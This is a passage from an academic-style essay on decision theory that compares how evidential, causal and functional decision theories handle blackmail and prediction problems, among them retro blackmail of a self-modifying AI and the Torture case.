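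Even so, they print a formula for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem that includes the condition Obs = full. This must be a slip, because their general formula has no such term and their calculation includes cases in which the predictor errs and box B is empty. If the functional agent followed the printed formula literally, it would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, the opposite of their verdict.

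*Cheating Death in Damascus* is less clear about updating. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as very much like CDT apart from its account of what depends on the agent, and add in a footnote that their favoured version has a few other important differences, which they don't describe. A reader could therefore take FDT to be CDT with a wider notion of dependence, update in the usual way, and conclude that FDT recommends paying. But the paper's calculation for the letter includes states in which the predictor sends no letter, which an agent who had updated on receiving the letter would have ruled out.

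### Which part of EDT is at fault?

If the predictor is perfect, any two of the termites, the forecast and the letter determine the third. When a causal agent imagines giving a different answer, she holds all three fixed. A functional agent changes the forecast and holds the termites fixed, so whether the letter arrives changes too. An evidential agent also changes the forecast but holds the letter fixed, so she has to change whether there are termites. A functional agent who updates on the letter does the same.

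Here are the verdicts, with the amount by which each agent thinks her choice is better.

| How the agent evaluates options | Updating on the letter | Not updating |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Pays ($999,000) | Refuses ($900) |
| Functional | Pays ($999,000) | Refuses ($900) |
| Causal | Refuses ($1,000) | Refuses ($100 to $900) |

The causal agent who doesn't update treats the forecast as already fixed, so she reasons that refusing to pay will save her $1,000 if the letter comes. She puts the probability that the letter will come between 10% and 90%, depending on what she thinks the predictor forecast.

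Yudkowsky and Soares explain EDT's failure differently. They say that its hypothetical scenarios preserve too many correlations, including ones with no mechanism behind them, while CDT's preserve too few and FDT's preserve the right ones. This is true of the evidential agent's calculation once she has the letter, because she treats a merely statistical link between paying and termites as a reason to pay. But that link appears only when she conditions on the letter. A functional agent who updates on the letter also pays, even though she relies only on the dependence between her procedure and an accurate forecast of it, which is a kind Yudkowsky and Soares approve of. FDT gives the right answer here because it doesn't update, and their explanation leaves this out.

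Updating alone also doesn't explain why an agent pays, since a causal agent updates and still refuses. Paying, if it is a mistake, requires the agent both to let the forecast vary with her choice and to hold the letter fixed. Removing either step is enough to make her refuse, so the case doesn't show which one a good theory should give up.

Other cases can separate the two diagnoses. Suppose that anxious people are more likely to pay and also more likely to have had their houses treated, so that 9% of payers have termites compared with 10% of refusers. This correlation exists before the predictor writes to anyone. An updateless evidential agent who doesn't know how anxious she is would expect to lose $90,910 as a payer and $100,000 as a refuser, so she would pay. FDT would have her refuse, because her procedure has no influence on whether anyone treated the house. Here the complaint about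 too many correlations seems right, and giving up updating doesn't help. (If she knows how anxious she is, she may be able to use the tickle defence.)

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an evidential agent who has seen the million and updated on it will also take the $1,000, whatever correlations she considers. Anyone who thinks she should leave the $1,000 therefore has to object to EDT's updating rather than to its reliance on excess correlations.

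Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presented policy selection and reasoning about logical impossibilities as two distinct insights. An evidentialist can refuse to pay when the letter arrives by adopting policy selection alone. She would still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and she wouldn't need a theory of what would follow if her decision procedure had a different output. But when both boxes are transparent, she would have to leave behind $1,000 that she can see, and many philosophers who think it's foolish to pay the blackmailer think this is foolish too.

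## Counterfactual blackmail and retro blackmail

A causal agent keeps its money when the termite letter comes, but it does much worse against someone who makes a real threat. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein follow their version of the letter case with two problems involving real threats, as objections to CDT. In both, the blackmailer creates the danger herself, and paying her removes it. Neither problem uses a letter with an exclusive "or".

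### Counterfactual blackmail

As in the scandal version of the letter, the agent is a wealthy artificial intelligence, and an honest researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. This time she has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once she deploys the virus, it will activate after 24 hours unless the agent wires her $100 million before then. She would send the agent a message proving that the virus is in place and demanding the money. But she is very averse to risk, so she will deploy the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

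Suppose the researcher has deployed the virus. A causal agent would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it pays. The researcher can predict this from the agent's source code, so she deploys the virus and collects the money. She would never threaten an agent she expected to refuse, so that agent would lose nothing.

An evidential agent that has received the message pays too. Its payment prevents the crash, so it isn't managing the news as it was in the termite case. Refusing is also worth far more here. A refuser avoids the threat entirely and saves $100 million, whereas refusers in the termite case came out only $900 ahead on average.

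An FDT agent considers what would happen if its procedure responded to the message with "pay" or with "refuse". If the output is "pay", the researcher foresees it and deploys the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. If the output is "refuse", she foresees that too and leaves the agent alone, so it refuses. As with the letter, this depends on FDT not updating on what the agent observes. An FDT agent that took the deployed virus as given, and allowed that the researcher might have made a mistake, would compare paying $100 million with losing $150 million, as the other agents do, and pay.

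### Choosing a policy early enough

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent can escape counterfactual blackmail by choosing policies instead of acts. Before the researcher reads the agent's code, its policy influences what she will find there. A policy of paying leads her to deploy the virus and costs the agent $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs nothing. The agent therefore adopts the policy of refusing and sticks to it if a message ever comes. Even an ordinary causal agent, if it knew beforehand that someone was about to steal its code and blackmail it, would pay up to $100 million to bind itself to refuse.

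However, the agent must choose its policy before the researcher reads its code. Suppose it chooses after she has read the code but before it learns whether she has deployed the virus. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to her expecting it to pay. She will deploy the virus with probability q, which the agent now regards as beyond its influence. The expected cost is therefore $100 million × q for a policy of paying and $150 million × q for a policy of refusing. The agent prefers to pay, although it has not updated on any message.

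This problem didn't come up with the termite letter, because refusing to pay the predictor was at least as good as paying, whatever the forecast. Against a real threat, a causal agent has to judge its policy from a time when the policy can still affect the forecast, but in retro blackmail there is no such time in the agent's life.

### Retro blackmail

The virus, the losses and the demand are the same as before. But the researcher now has the agent's *original* source code, the code it started out with, and the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. Things happen in this order:

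1. The researcher obtains a copy of the original code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, may modify itself so that it will refuse any such demand.
3. The researcher, who knows that the agent had this chance, predicts from the original code whether it would now pay, and decides whether to deploy the virus.
4. If she has deployed it, the agent pays or refuses.

To make her prediction, the researcher must work out what the original code would do at the second step. If an agent with that code would install the protective patch, she will predict that the agent will refuse and will leave the agent alone. It seems obvious that the agent should install the patch.

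A causal agent declines. The prediction depends on the copy, and nothing the agent does to itself now has any effect on the copy. These are its losses as it sees them:

| | Researcher expects payment | Researcher expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch | $150 million | $0 |
| Declines the patch | $100 million | $0 |

The patch never helps, and it costs $50 million if the researcher has deployed the virus. Its expected cost is therefore $50 million × q, where q is again the probability that she expects payment. If the agent is certain that its copy would decline the patch, q is 1, and the agent would pay nearly $50 million to avoid installing it. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. An agent that paid this much and then gave in to the blackmailer would lose $149 million in all, whereas it would have lost nothing if it had installed the patch.

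Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent could consistently hold q at 1. If it is certain that its copy would decline the patch, it declines too, and its belief is correct. The opposite belief is nearly consistent. An agent certain that its copy would install the patch expects to lose nothing either way, so it has no reason to decline. But the slightest doubt about the copy would make it decline.

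Offering the patch earlier wouldn't help. Even before the researcher obtained any code, a causal agent would see no benefit in protecting itself, because she was going to obtain the original code, which no later modification can change. Choosing a whole policy by its causal effects fails for the same reason. At any moment after the agent starts running, paying costs $100 million × q and refusing costs $150 million × q, as they did for the agent that chose its policy too late. Only the programmer who wrote the original code could have influenced the forecast, and a programmer who followed CDT would have built an agent that refuses.

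### Can a causal agent repair itself?

Retro blackmail is Soares and Fallenstein's argument that an AI using CDT can't be relied on to notice and fix the flaws in its decision theory, however capable it is. They illustrate the general problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. A causal agent knows that it will soon be copied and then play against its copy. If it can modify itself before the copying, it makes itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it can modify itself only after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged. By then it regards the copy's decision as independent of its own, so it expects to gain by defecting, and so does the copy.

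The agent wants the same thing at both times, but it counts only effects that come after it chooses. If it could rewrite itself at time t, it would become an agent that does well when the predictor gets its information after t and badly when the predictor already has it. In the discussion of *Can you control the past*, a commenter calls the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT" and objects that it still ignores correlations that existed before the agent modified itself. Someone with an old copy of the agent's code can therefore still exploit it, and the agent won't fix this because it isn't a flaw by the agent's own standards.

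A functional agent, by contrast, considers that its own procedure and the researcher's forecast both depend on what its original code does when it gets the chance to modify itself. If the code installs the patch, the researcher foresees this and doesn't deploy the virus. If the code declines the patch, she deploys the virus, and an agent that would give in loses $100 million. So the functional agent installs the patch, unless it already knows that it would refuse to pay without it.

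Soares and Fallenstein apply updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT due to Wei Dai, to a version without the patch. They give a simple algorithm two policies, "pay" and "refuse", and a list of outcomes in order of preference, 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm starts with the best outcome and searches for a proof that one of the policies leads to it. It cannot prove that paying leads to 0, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It can prove that refusing does, because the instance of the algorithm that she examines would refuse too, so it selects "refuse".

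The patch protects the agent only if the researcher can foresee it. If the programmers secretly installed it after she had copied the code, and she could not have foreseen it, she would still deploy the virus, and the agent would refuse to pay and lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein accept the parallel point about the prisoner's dilemma, where someone who can reprogram one player after the copying should make it defect. A causal agent treats its own decision to install the patch as if it were such a surprise. But the researcher has the code that will make the decision, so it is unlikely to surprise her.

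### What an evidential agent does

Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is also unstable under self-modification, for similar reasons. They don't develop the argument, and retro blackmail affects an evidential agent quite differently.

Suppose the agent is offered the patch before it knows whether the researcher has deployed the virus. It has the same code as the copy, so its own choice is excellent evidence of what the copy would do. It can expect the researcher to have predicted a refusal if it installs the patch, in which case it loses nothing, and to have predicted payment if it declines, in which case it loses $100 million. It therefore installs the patch, and would pay up to $100 million for it. It makes no difference that the researcher copied the code long ago, because EDT treats correlations with the past the same way as correlations with the future.

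The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the researcher always threatens agents that would pay, but also deploys the virus against a fraction e of those that would refuse. Installing the patch then has an expected cost of $150 million × e, while declining it costs $100 million, so the evidential agent installs it as long as e is below two thirds. A functional agent that wasn't already protected would use the same threshold.

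If the agent first learns that the researcher has deployed the virus, its answer changes, even if only a minute has passed. Installing the patch would now make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million, so it declines the patch and pays. Soares and Fallenstein are therefore right that EDT is unstable, since an evidential agent would like to stop its later self from following EDT. But the instability has a rather different source than it does for a causal agent, which has no reason to install the patch once the copied code is beyond its influence, whereas an evidential agent still has a reason until it learns how the researcher's prediction came out. In the case Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent can install the patch before the researcher has decided, so an evidential agent installs it and escapes the blackmail.

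That escape depends on the agent knowing little about itself. If it had read a record of its copy declining the patch, its own choice would give it no new evidence about the forecast, and the patch would seem to cost $50 million, as it does to a causal agent. Enough self-knowledge could have the same effect, in which case the tickle defence, which was meant to help EDT with the termite letter, would leave the agent worse off here.

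The table compares the three blackmail cases. In the two rows for policies, the agent chooses as early in its life as it can how to respond to each message it might get.

| | Termite letter | Counterfactual blackmail, virus deployed | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays | Installs the patch and escapes |
| CDT | Refuses | Pays | Declines the patch and pays |
| EDT with policies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses even without the patch |
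| CDT with policies | Refuses | Refuses | Declines the patch and pays |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses even without the patch |

Soares and Fallenstein use counterfactual blackmail to argue for choosing policies, and retro blackmail to argue that an agent must also reason about what would follow if its algorithm had a different output. The first argument applies to both CDT and EDT. The second works against CDT, but an evidential agent that chooses policies gets the same results as FDT in all three cases without any account of logical impossibilities. This agent still has EDT's problem with options of probability zero, which Soares and Fallenstein also worry about.

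### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a more ordinary blackmail story to ask whether it is rational to refuse. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If she blackmails him and he exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret will come out too, and both will suffer. He would be better off paying her, and she knows this, so she has good reason to blackmail him. If Donald were known to be irrational enough to expose her regardless of the harm to himself, she would leave him alone.

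Schwarz considers this one of many situations in which people would be better off if they were irrational. A disposition to refuse may be very profitable, he argues, but that doesn't make refusing rational when the threat comes anyway. He illustrates this with a smaller demand. Someone can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to hide an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so he has no reputation to protect. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay and that FDT is wrong to tell him to refuse. He considers it irrelevant that refusers are seldom blackmailed, because someone who is already being blackmailed can no longer avoid it.

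Schwarz admits this isn't much of an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational, and Schwarz says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

A 2022 commenter on Schwarz's post denied that FDT has this consequence, arguing that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of what they would do. Schwarz replied that this depends on how often he does so, and that FDT still recommends refusing to pay the $1 if the blackmailer is reliable enough. The calculation used for the patch shows how reliable he must be. Let H be the harm and d the demand, and suppose again that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction e of those who would refuse. A refuser then expects to lose eH and a payer loses d, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is less than d/H. For a harm of $100,000 and a demand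 of $1, this means the blackmailer must threaten fewer than one refuser in 100,000. If the demand is $99,000, the threshold rises to 99% of refusers.

So under FDT, people should pay trivial demands from any blackmailer with a realistic error rate, which makes the theory less extreme than Schwarz's example suggests. But Schwarz is right that, in principle, there is some error rate at which an FDT agent lets himself be ruined to save $1, even though he knows the blackmailer has threatened him.

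### Who does better?

Defenders of FDT often reply that FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people facing the $1 demand, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. If we compare whole lives, FDT agents may well do better, because blackmailers mostly avoid them. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would care about the second comparison. Schwarz accepts that it is of some interest, but he doesn't think it tests which choices are rational.

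He also thinks the engineer could instead build a causal agent with different desires. If Donald were so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing would be the right choice under CDT. In the virus case, the agent would have to dislike giving in to threats more than it dislikes losing $50 million. If the programmer gave it this attitude at the start, it would be safe from retro blackmail too, because the researcher would find the attitude in the original code. But a causal agent that lacked the attitude would not give it to itself in time, for the same reason it declines the patch.

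The 2022 commenter objects that this mixes up an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them, and leaves no standard for judging decision theories. The objection seems fair if the agent's only goal is to make money and the pride was added as a trick. It is less convincing for people, who often care about things like pride for their own sake.

The functional theorist can also question Schwarz's claim that avoiding blackmail is not an option. Soares and Fallenstein say, much as Soares did about the letter, that an agent that refuses is in a sense acting as if it might be only part of the researcher's prediction. A LessWrong user quoted under Schwarz's post goes further, saying that the victim's decision determines whether he is real or hypothetical. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

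The strength of this reply depends on how the blackmailer makes predictions. Suppose the researcher runs a complete simulation of the agent, which sees a simulated virus and can't tell that it is in a simulation. An agent that sees the virus then can't be sure that it is the real agent. Suppose it assigns probability s to being the simulation, cares only about the real agent's money, and expects the real agent to pay if blackmailed. If it is the simulation, refusing saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, refusing costs an extra $50 million. It should therefore refuse if s exceeds one third. The simulation's answer causes the researcher's decision, so this is an ordinary causal calculation, and a causal agent could refuse for this reason without using FDT.

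But a researcher who reads the code and sees that it follows CDT doesn't simulate anyone, so there is no simulation that the agent could be. FDT is supposed to recommend refusing in this case too. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that FDT doesn't really make sense without further metaphysical assumptions, such as that you might be inside an abstract computation, and urges its proponents to state them openly. A proponent could answer that the agent only needs to consider what would follow from its procedure's output, and doesn't need to doubt its own existence. That position is more modest, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's question of why an agent that is certain it is being blackmailed should care about what would follow from that output.

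### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

Both sides agree that an agent should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the researcher reads its code. One could therefore read FDT as a theory of which commitments to make, and use another theory to judge which choices are rational. On this reading, an agent that lets the virus activate is keeping a commitment that it had good reason to make but was unlucky to have to keep.

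This fits with what Schwarz says about Newcomb's problem. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he describes a bound agent as an automaton that carries out a plan. It may be rational to bind oneself to take one box, but someone who has done so will take one box without *deciding* to when the time comes. Schwarz could say the same about an agent that has bound itself to refuse blackmail.

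Schwarz is more doubtful about commitments made just in case. Wolfgang Spohn suggests that we should bind ourselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem even if we don't know that we will ever face it. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people disposed to take one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. One could construct a similar blackmail case, in which a researcher never asks for money and releases her virus on agents who would refuse to pay. Schwarz argues that unless we know which sort of person we will meet, we can't say that the commitment is worth making.

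A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that demons like this are rare, while people who offer trust to those they judge trustworthy are everywhere. This seems right, and blackmailers who prefer victims likely to pay are surely more common than people who punish refusers for no gain. But the case for the commitment then depends on facts about the agent's world, which the agent could be wrong about.

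The commitment reading also doesn't give all of FDT's recommendations. An agent that has never made a commitment has none to keep when it finds that the researcher has deployed the virus, but FDT still recommends refusing. The two also differ on retro blackmail. A causal agent deciding which commitments to make will see no point in one that protects it against forecasts based on its original code, so it will become an instance of Son-of-CDT. This difference may hardly matter for human beings, since nobody keeps an accurate copy of how a person's mind worked before she first thought about commitments, but it would matter for a program whose early versions are archived.

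### A blackmailer who commits

The researcher in these cases responds to what she expects the agent to do. If the agent can gain by committing itself, she may be able to as well. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss a blackmailer who does this, but they describe a game from Slepnev that raises the same difficulty. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9, confident that it will foresee this and write 1, which it does. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse.

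The researcher could try something similar by committing to deploy the virus whether or not she expects payment. Here are the results in millions of dollars, with hers first.

| | Agent always pays | Agent pays only a committed blackmailer | Agent never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher deploys if she expects payment | +100, −100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Researcher always deploys | +100, −100 | +100, −100 | −150, −150 |

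Her commitment makes a difference only against the agents in the last two columns. It wins her $100 million from one and costs her $150 million against the other.

If the blackmailer has committed herself without considering how the agent would respond, the agent's procedure doesn't affect whether she deploys the virus. A functional agent that knows this will pay, since paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. But if she first works out how the agent would respond, and commits herself only if it would pay, her decision to commit depends on the agent's procedure, just as her decision to deploy the virus did before. The functional agent will then refuse, so she won't commit herself.

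She can therefore get money from a functional agent only by committing herself blindly, like the human who writes 9. This is a gamble, because the agent may still not pay. If she assigns probability w to the agent paying a committed blackmailer, and thinks it otherwise never pays, her expected gain in millions is 100w − 150(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 60%. The risk-averse researcher whom Soares and Fallenstein describe would need to be much surer than that.

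The agent might try to prevent such gambles by refusing even committed blackmailers. This works if blackmailers take the agent's policy into account before they commit themselves. If they don't, the agent and the researcher lose $150 million each, just as two players who both write 9 get nothing. To use FDT to decide when the agent should give way, we would need to know whether the researcher's commitment depends on the agent's procedure. Nobody yet knows how to work that out in general when two parties are each trying to predict the other.

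## Other cases in which evidential agents pay for good news

Unlike retro blackmail, which is a problem for causal agents, the cases most like the termite letter are problems for EDT. In each, an evidential agent pays for favourable evidence about something she can't affect. This evidence arises in different ways, so a defence of EDT that works against one case may fail against another.

### The smoking lesion

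Brian Skyrms published the smoking lesion problem in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. The cancer also affects 1% of people without the lesion, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If almost all smokers have the lesion and almost nobody else does, an evidential agent expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from smoking and $990,000 from abstaining, so she abstains. Causal and functional agents smoke, since abstaining can't remove the lesion.

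The correlation comes from a common cause, and it holds in the whole population, not just among people who have received a letter. As with Coco's chocolate, the tickle defence therefore applies unless the agent is unsure of her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there would be no such correlation among evidential agents, because none of them would smoke. The agent must therefore be living, without knowing it, among people who decide differently from her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse" and advise philosophers to abandon the problem, although their abstract lists it among FDT's successes.

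### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a replacement in which an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, in which case she would lose $900. Taking the $1 is better news, so she takes it. This makes her belief true, because she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes. When that happens, she does lose $900.

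The opposite expectation is also self-confirming. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $100, taking the $1 suggests a ray and a loss of $999, so she takes the $100. Her choice therefore depends on what she expected to do, and she chooses badly only if she is extremely confident that she will take the $1. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a billion. If she gives herself even a ten-in-a-billion chance of taking the $100 deliberately, the probability of a ray given that she takes it is only one in eleven. The expected hospital bill is then about $91, which is less than the extra $99 she gets, so she takes the $100.

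An evidentialist can reply that the agent's beliefs are at fault, since someone who prefers $100 to $1 has no reason to start out so sure that she will take the $1. The critics answer that causal and functional agents with the same strange belief would take the $100 and prove the belief wrong. That is an advantage, but the blackmail letter is a stronger case against evidential decision theory, because there an evidential agent pays whether or not she expected to, as long as she wasn't certain.

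Self-knowledge doesn't help her with the cosmic ray, since taking the $100 is evidence of a ray precisely because she knows she is inclined to take the $1. She can do better by evaluating decisions instead of acts. If the ray interferes only after she has decided, then deciding to take the $100 is not evidence of a ray. This approach wouldn't help with the letter, because deciding to pay is as good a sign of a sound house as paying.

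### Bets on baseball

Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) describes Mary, an evidential agent who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of these games, and she must choose one of two bets before each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | Wins $1 | Loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | Loses $1 | Wins $2 |

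Betting on the Yankees every time would earn her an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents a game, and betting on the Red Sox would lose her 70 cents. But just before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her choice and the game tells her whether she will win her bet. Either way, she bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal agent who sticks to her estimate that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning bets on them and gains an average of 70 cents.

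The predictor's announcement has the same logical form as the letter. "You will lose" is true if and only if exactly one of these holds: the Yankees win, or Mary bets on the Yankees. Before she hears the announcement, her bets have no connection with the results. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) lists this case and Soares and Fallenstein's paper as sources of the same objection to EDT. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and here causal agents can ask evidential agents the same question.

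Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, reply that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when it makes sense to believe in backward causation. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains the second objection in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). Before the announcement, EDT favours the Yankees. Afterwards, it favours the Red Sox, which are by then the better bet. Among people told they will win, Red Sox bettors win twice as much as Yankees bettors, and among people told they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose half as much. So Mary never makes a bet that she expects, at the time, to do worse than the other. An evidentialist can say the same about paying when the letter comes.

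The claim that causal agents do well here is also doubtful. In a note, Arntzenius assumes that the causal agent has no opinion about which bet she will make. But if she understands her own theory, is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, and hears that she will lose, she must conclude that the Yankees will lose, which makes betting on the Red Sox look better. Wells shows that she can't foresee herself always betting on the Yankees, and that she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as an evidential agent would. The letter in XOR blackmail avoids this difficulty, since a causal agent does better by refusing to pay, whatever she believes about herself. It also doesn't require anyone to foresee the result of a game, because whether there are termites is settled before the predictor writes.

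### A box and a light

Wells thinks that comparing people's wealth can test their decisions only if they had equal opportunities. He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who leaves the $1,000 in the other box every month will end up far richer than a green-eyed woman who always takes both boxes, but only because of his eye color. In Wells's view, one-boxers in the original problem are rich for much the same reason, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

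He therefore designs a case in which a fair coin determines what everyone is offered. The box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must accept the box, but she can either take it for free or, absurd as it seems, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light according to both the forecast and the box's contents.

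| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | On or off at random |
| Box holds the invoice | On or off at random | Light off |

She may look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. If she looks and the predictor is perfect, an evidential agent expects the following.

| | If she pays $3,000 | If she takes it for free |
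|---|---|---|
| Light on | Gains $3,000 | Gains $2,667 |
| Light off | Loses $3,667 | Loses $4,000 |

When the light is on, paying guarantees that the box holds the cheque, because the predictor would have foreseen the payment and would not have turned the light on if the box held an invoice. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice. When the light is off, taking the box for free guarantees the invoice, while paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque. So she pays the $3,000 whether the light is on or off.

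Before looking, she thinks this would be a mistake, since she would lose $2,000 on average by paying and gain $1,000 by taking the box for free. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that this also happens if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

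As with the letter, the evidential agent's trouble comes from a signal that depends both on a fact outside her control and on a forecast of her choice. She could avoid the trouble if she could bind herself not to pay for the box. Wells answers that her inability to bind herself can't explain why she does worse than a causal agent, who can't bind herself either.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports a different objection from Arif Ahmed. The two agents expect different things of their later selves, so they don't face the same problem when they decide whether to look. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this objection. Weatherson doesn't, because the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations. The one-boxer thinks the opaque box is full, and the two-boxer thinks it is empty. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't cite their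 winnings in Newcomb's problem in their favor.

Weatherson adds a game to which Ahmed's objection doesn't apply. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then tries to guess the coin. An evidential agent says "up" after heads and "down" after tails, which lets the demon infer how the coin landed, and she averages 42 units of utility. An agent who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT says "up" both times, which gives the demon no information about the coin, and averages 127. But this is mostly because the player gets 400 if the demon guesses wrongly after heads. If that prize were 50, both agents would play as before and the evidential agent would do better. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists shouldn't rely on average winnings to defend their theory, not that EDT is false.

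### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case against EDT that needs no strange predictor. In the one they call Torture, kidnappers toss a fair coin without showing it to their prisoner, John. If it has landed heads, they will eventually let him go unharmed, and if it has landed tails, they will torture him. Before he learns which, he goes through two rounds of the following:

1. A light flashes. After heads it is green with 90% probability and red with 10%, and after tails it is the other way round.
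2. If the light is green, John has nothing to decide. If it is red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round.
3. The kidnappers erase his memory of the round.

John is certain that he decides the same way whenever he sees a red light. He now sees one and doesn't know which round he is in. Paying in the second round would achieve nothing, since there are no later rounds, and paying in the first would only change the colour of a light.

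To see why an evidential agent pays, imagine 100 prisoners whose coins landed heads and 100 whose coins landed tails. Here is how many red lights they see over the two rounds.

| | Red lights after heads | Red lights after tails | Share of red lights that follow tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody pays | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| If everybody pays | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

If everybody pays, 10 of the prisoners with heads see red in the first round and therefore see it again in the second. Nine of the other 90 see red in the second round by chance, which makes 29 red lights over the two rounds. Paying also adds nine red lights after tails. Since only half of the added lights mean torture, a red light becomes slightly less alarming.

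John's probability of torture is therefore 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. He might have to pay in both rounds, but an evidential agent would still pay if he thinks torture is more than about $60 worse than going free. The kidnappers torture 100 of the 200 prisoners whether or not anybody pays. Causal and functional agents keep their money, because neither John's act nor his decision procedure affects how the coin landed.

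Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines. A company warns her the day before each attack, and for an extra fee it will also send warnings at random, which makes each warning less bad news. Even an evidential agent wouldn't buy this service in advance, because it doesn't change the number of migraines. But once a warning has arrived, she would be glad to learn that she had bought the service, and John in effect pays now to get evidence that he paid earlier.

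### Which moment is it?

The figures assume that John can treat seeing red *now* as evidence about the coin. He can't according to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which holds that information about one's own place in time has no bearing on what the world as a whole is like. He learns only that he sees red at least once. Of the 200 prisoners, 19 with heads and 99 with tails see red at least once, whether or not they pay. His probability of torture is 83.9% either way, so he keeps his dollar.

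Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject this view, but they also change the case so that the result doesn't depend on it. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John now can't have the same experience twice, and they argue that all the main views about such beliefs then give the same answer. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is again 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does.

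The change creates a problem, however, because John could now pay on seeing one brightness of red light and not the other. Isaacs and Levinstein say, without giving the calculation, that he would prefer to pay on seeing any red light. That seems wrong. A dim red light is less alarming if he pays on seeing a *bright* one, since only this could have produced extra dim red lights. When he sees a dim light, he would therefore do best to be someone who pays only on seeing bright ones, which also gives 86.7% and saves him the dollar. So John pays on seeing the dim light only because he is certain that he treats both kinds alike. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, needs a similar assumption to construct bets that make forgetful evidential agents lose money. The assumption is that an agent's act is evidence of what she would do when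 her information is different but symmetrical. This is plausible for bright and dim lights, but it is an extra assumption about how John sees himself.

### Is Torture a stronger case than the letter?

Isaacs and Levinstein give two main reasons for thinking that it is. First, the only prediction in it is John's ordinary knowledge of how he would behave. Second, John tampers with the signal to get better news, whereas the homeowner who pays the blackmailer doesn't interfere with anything.

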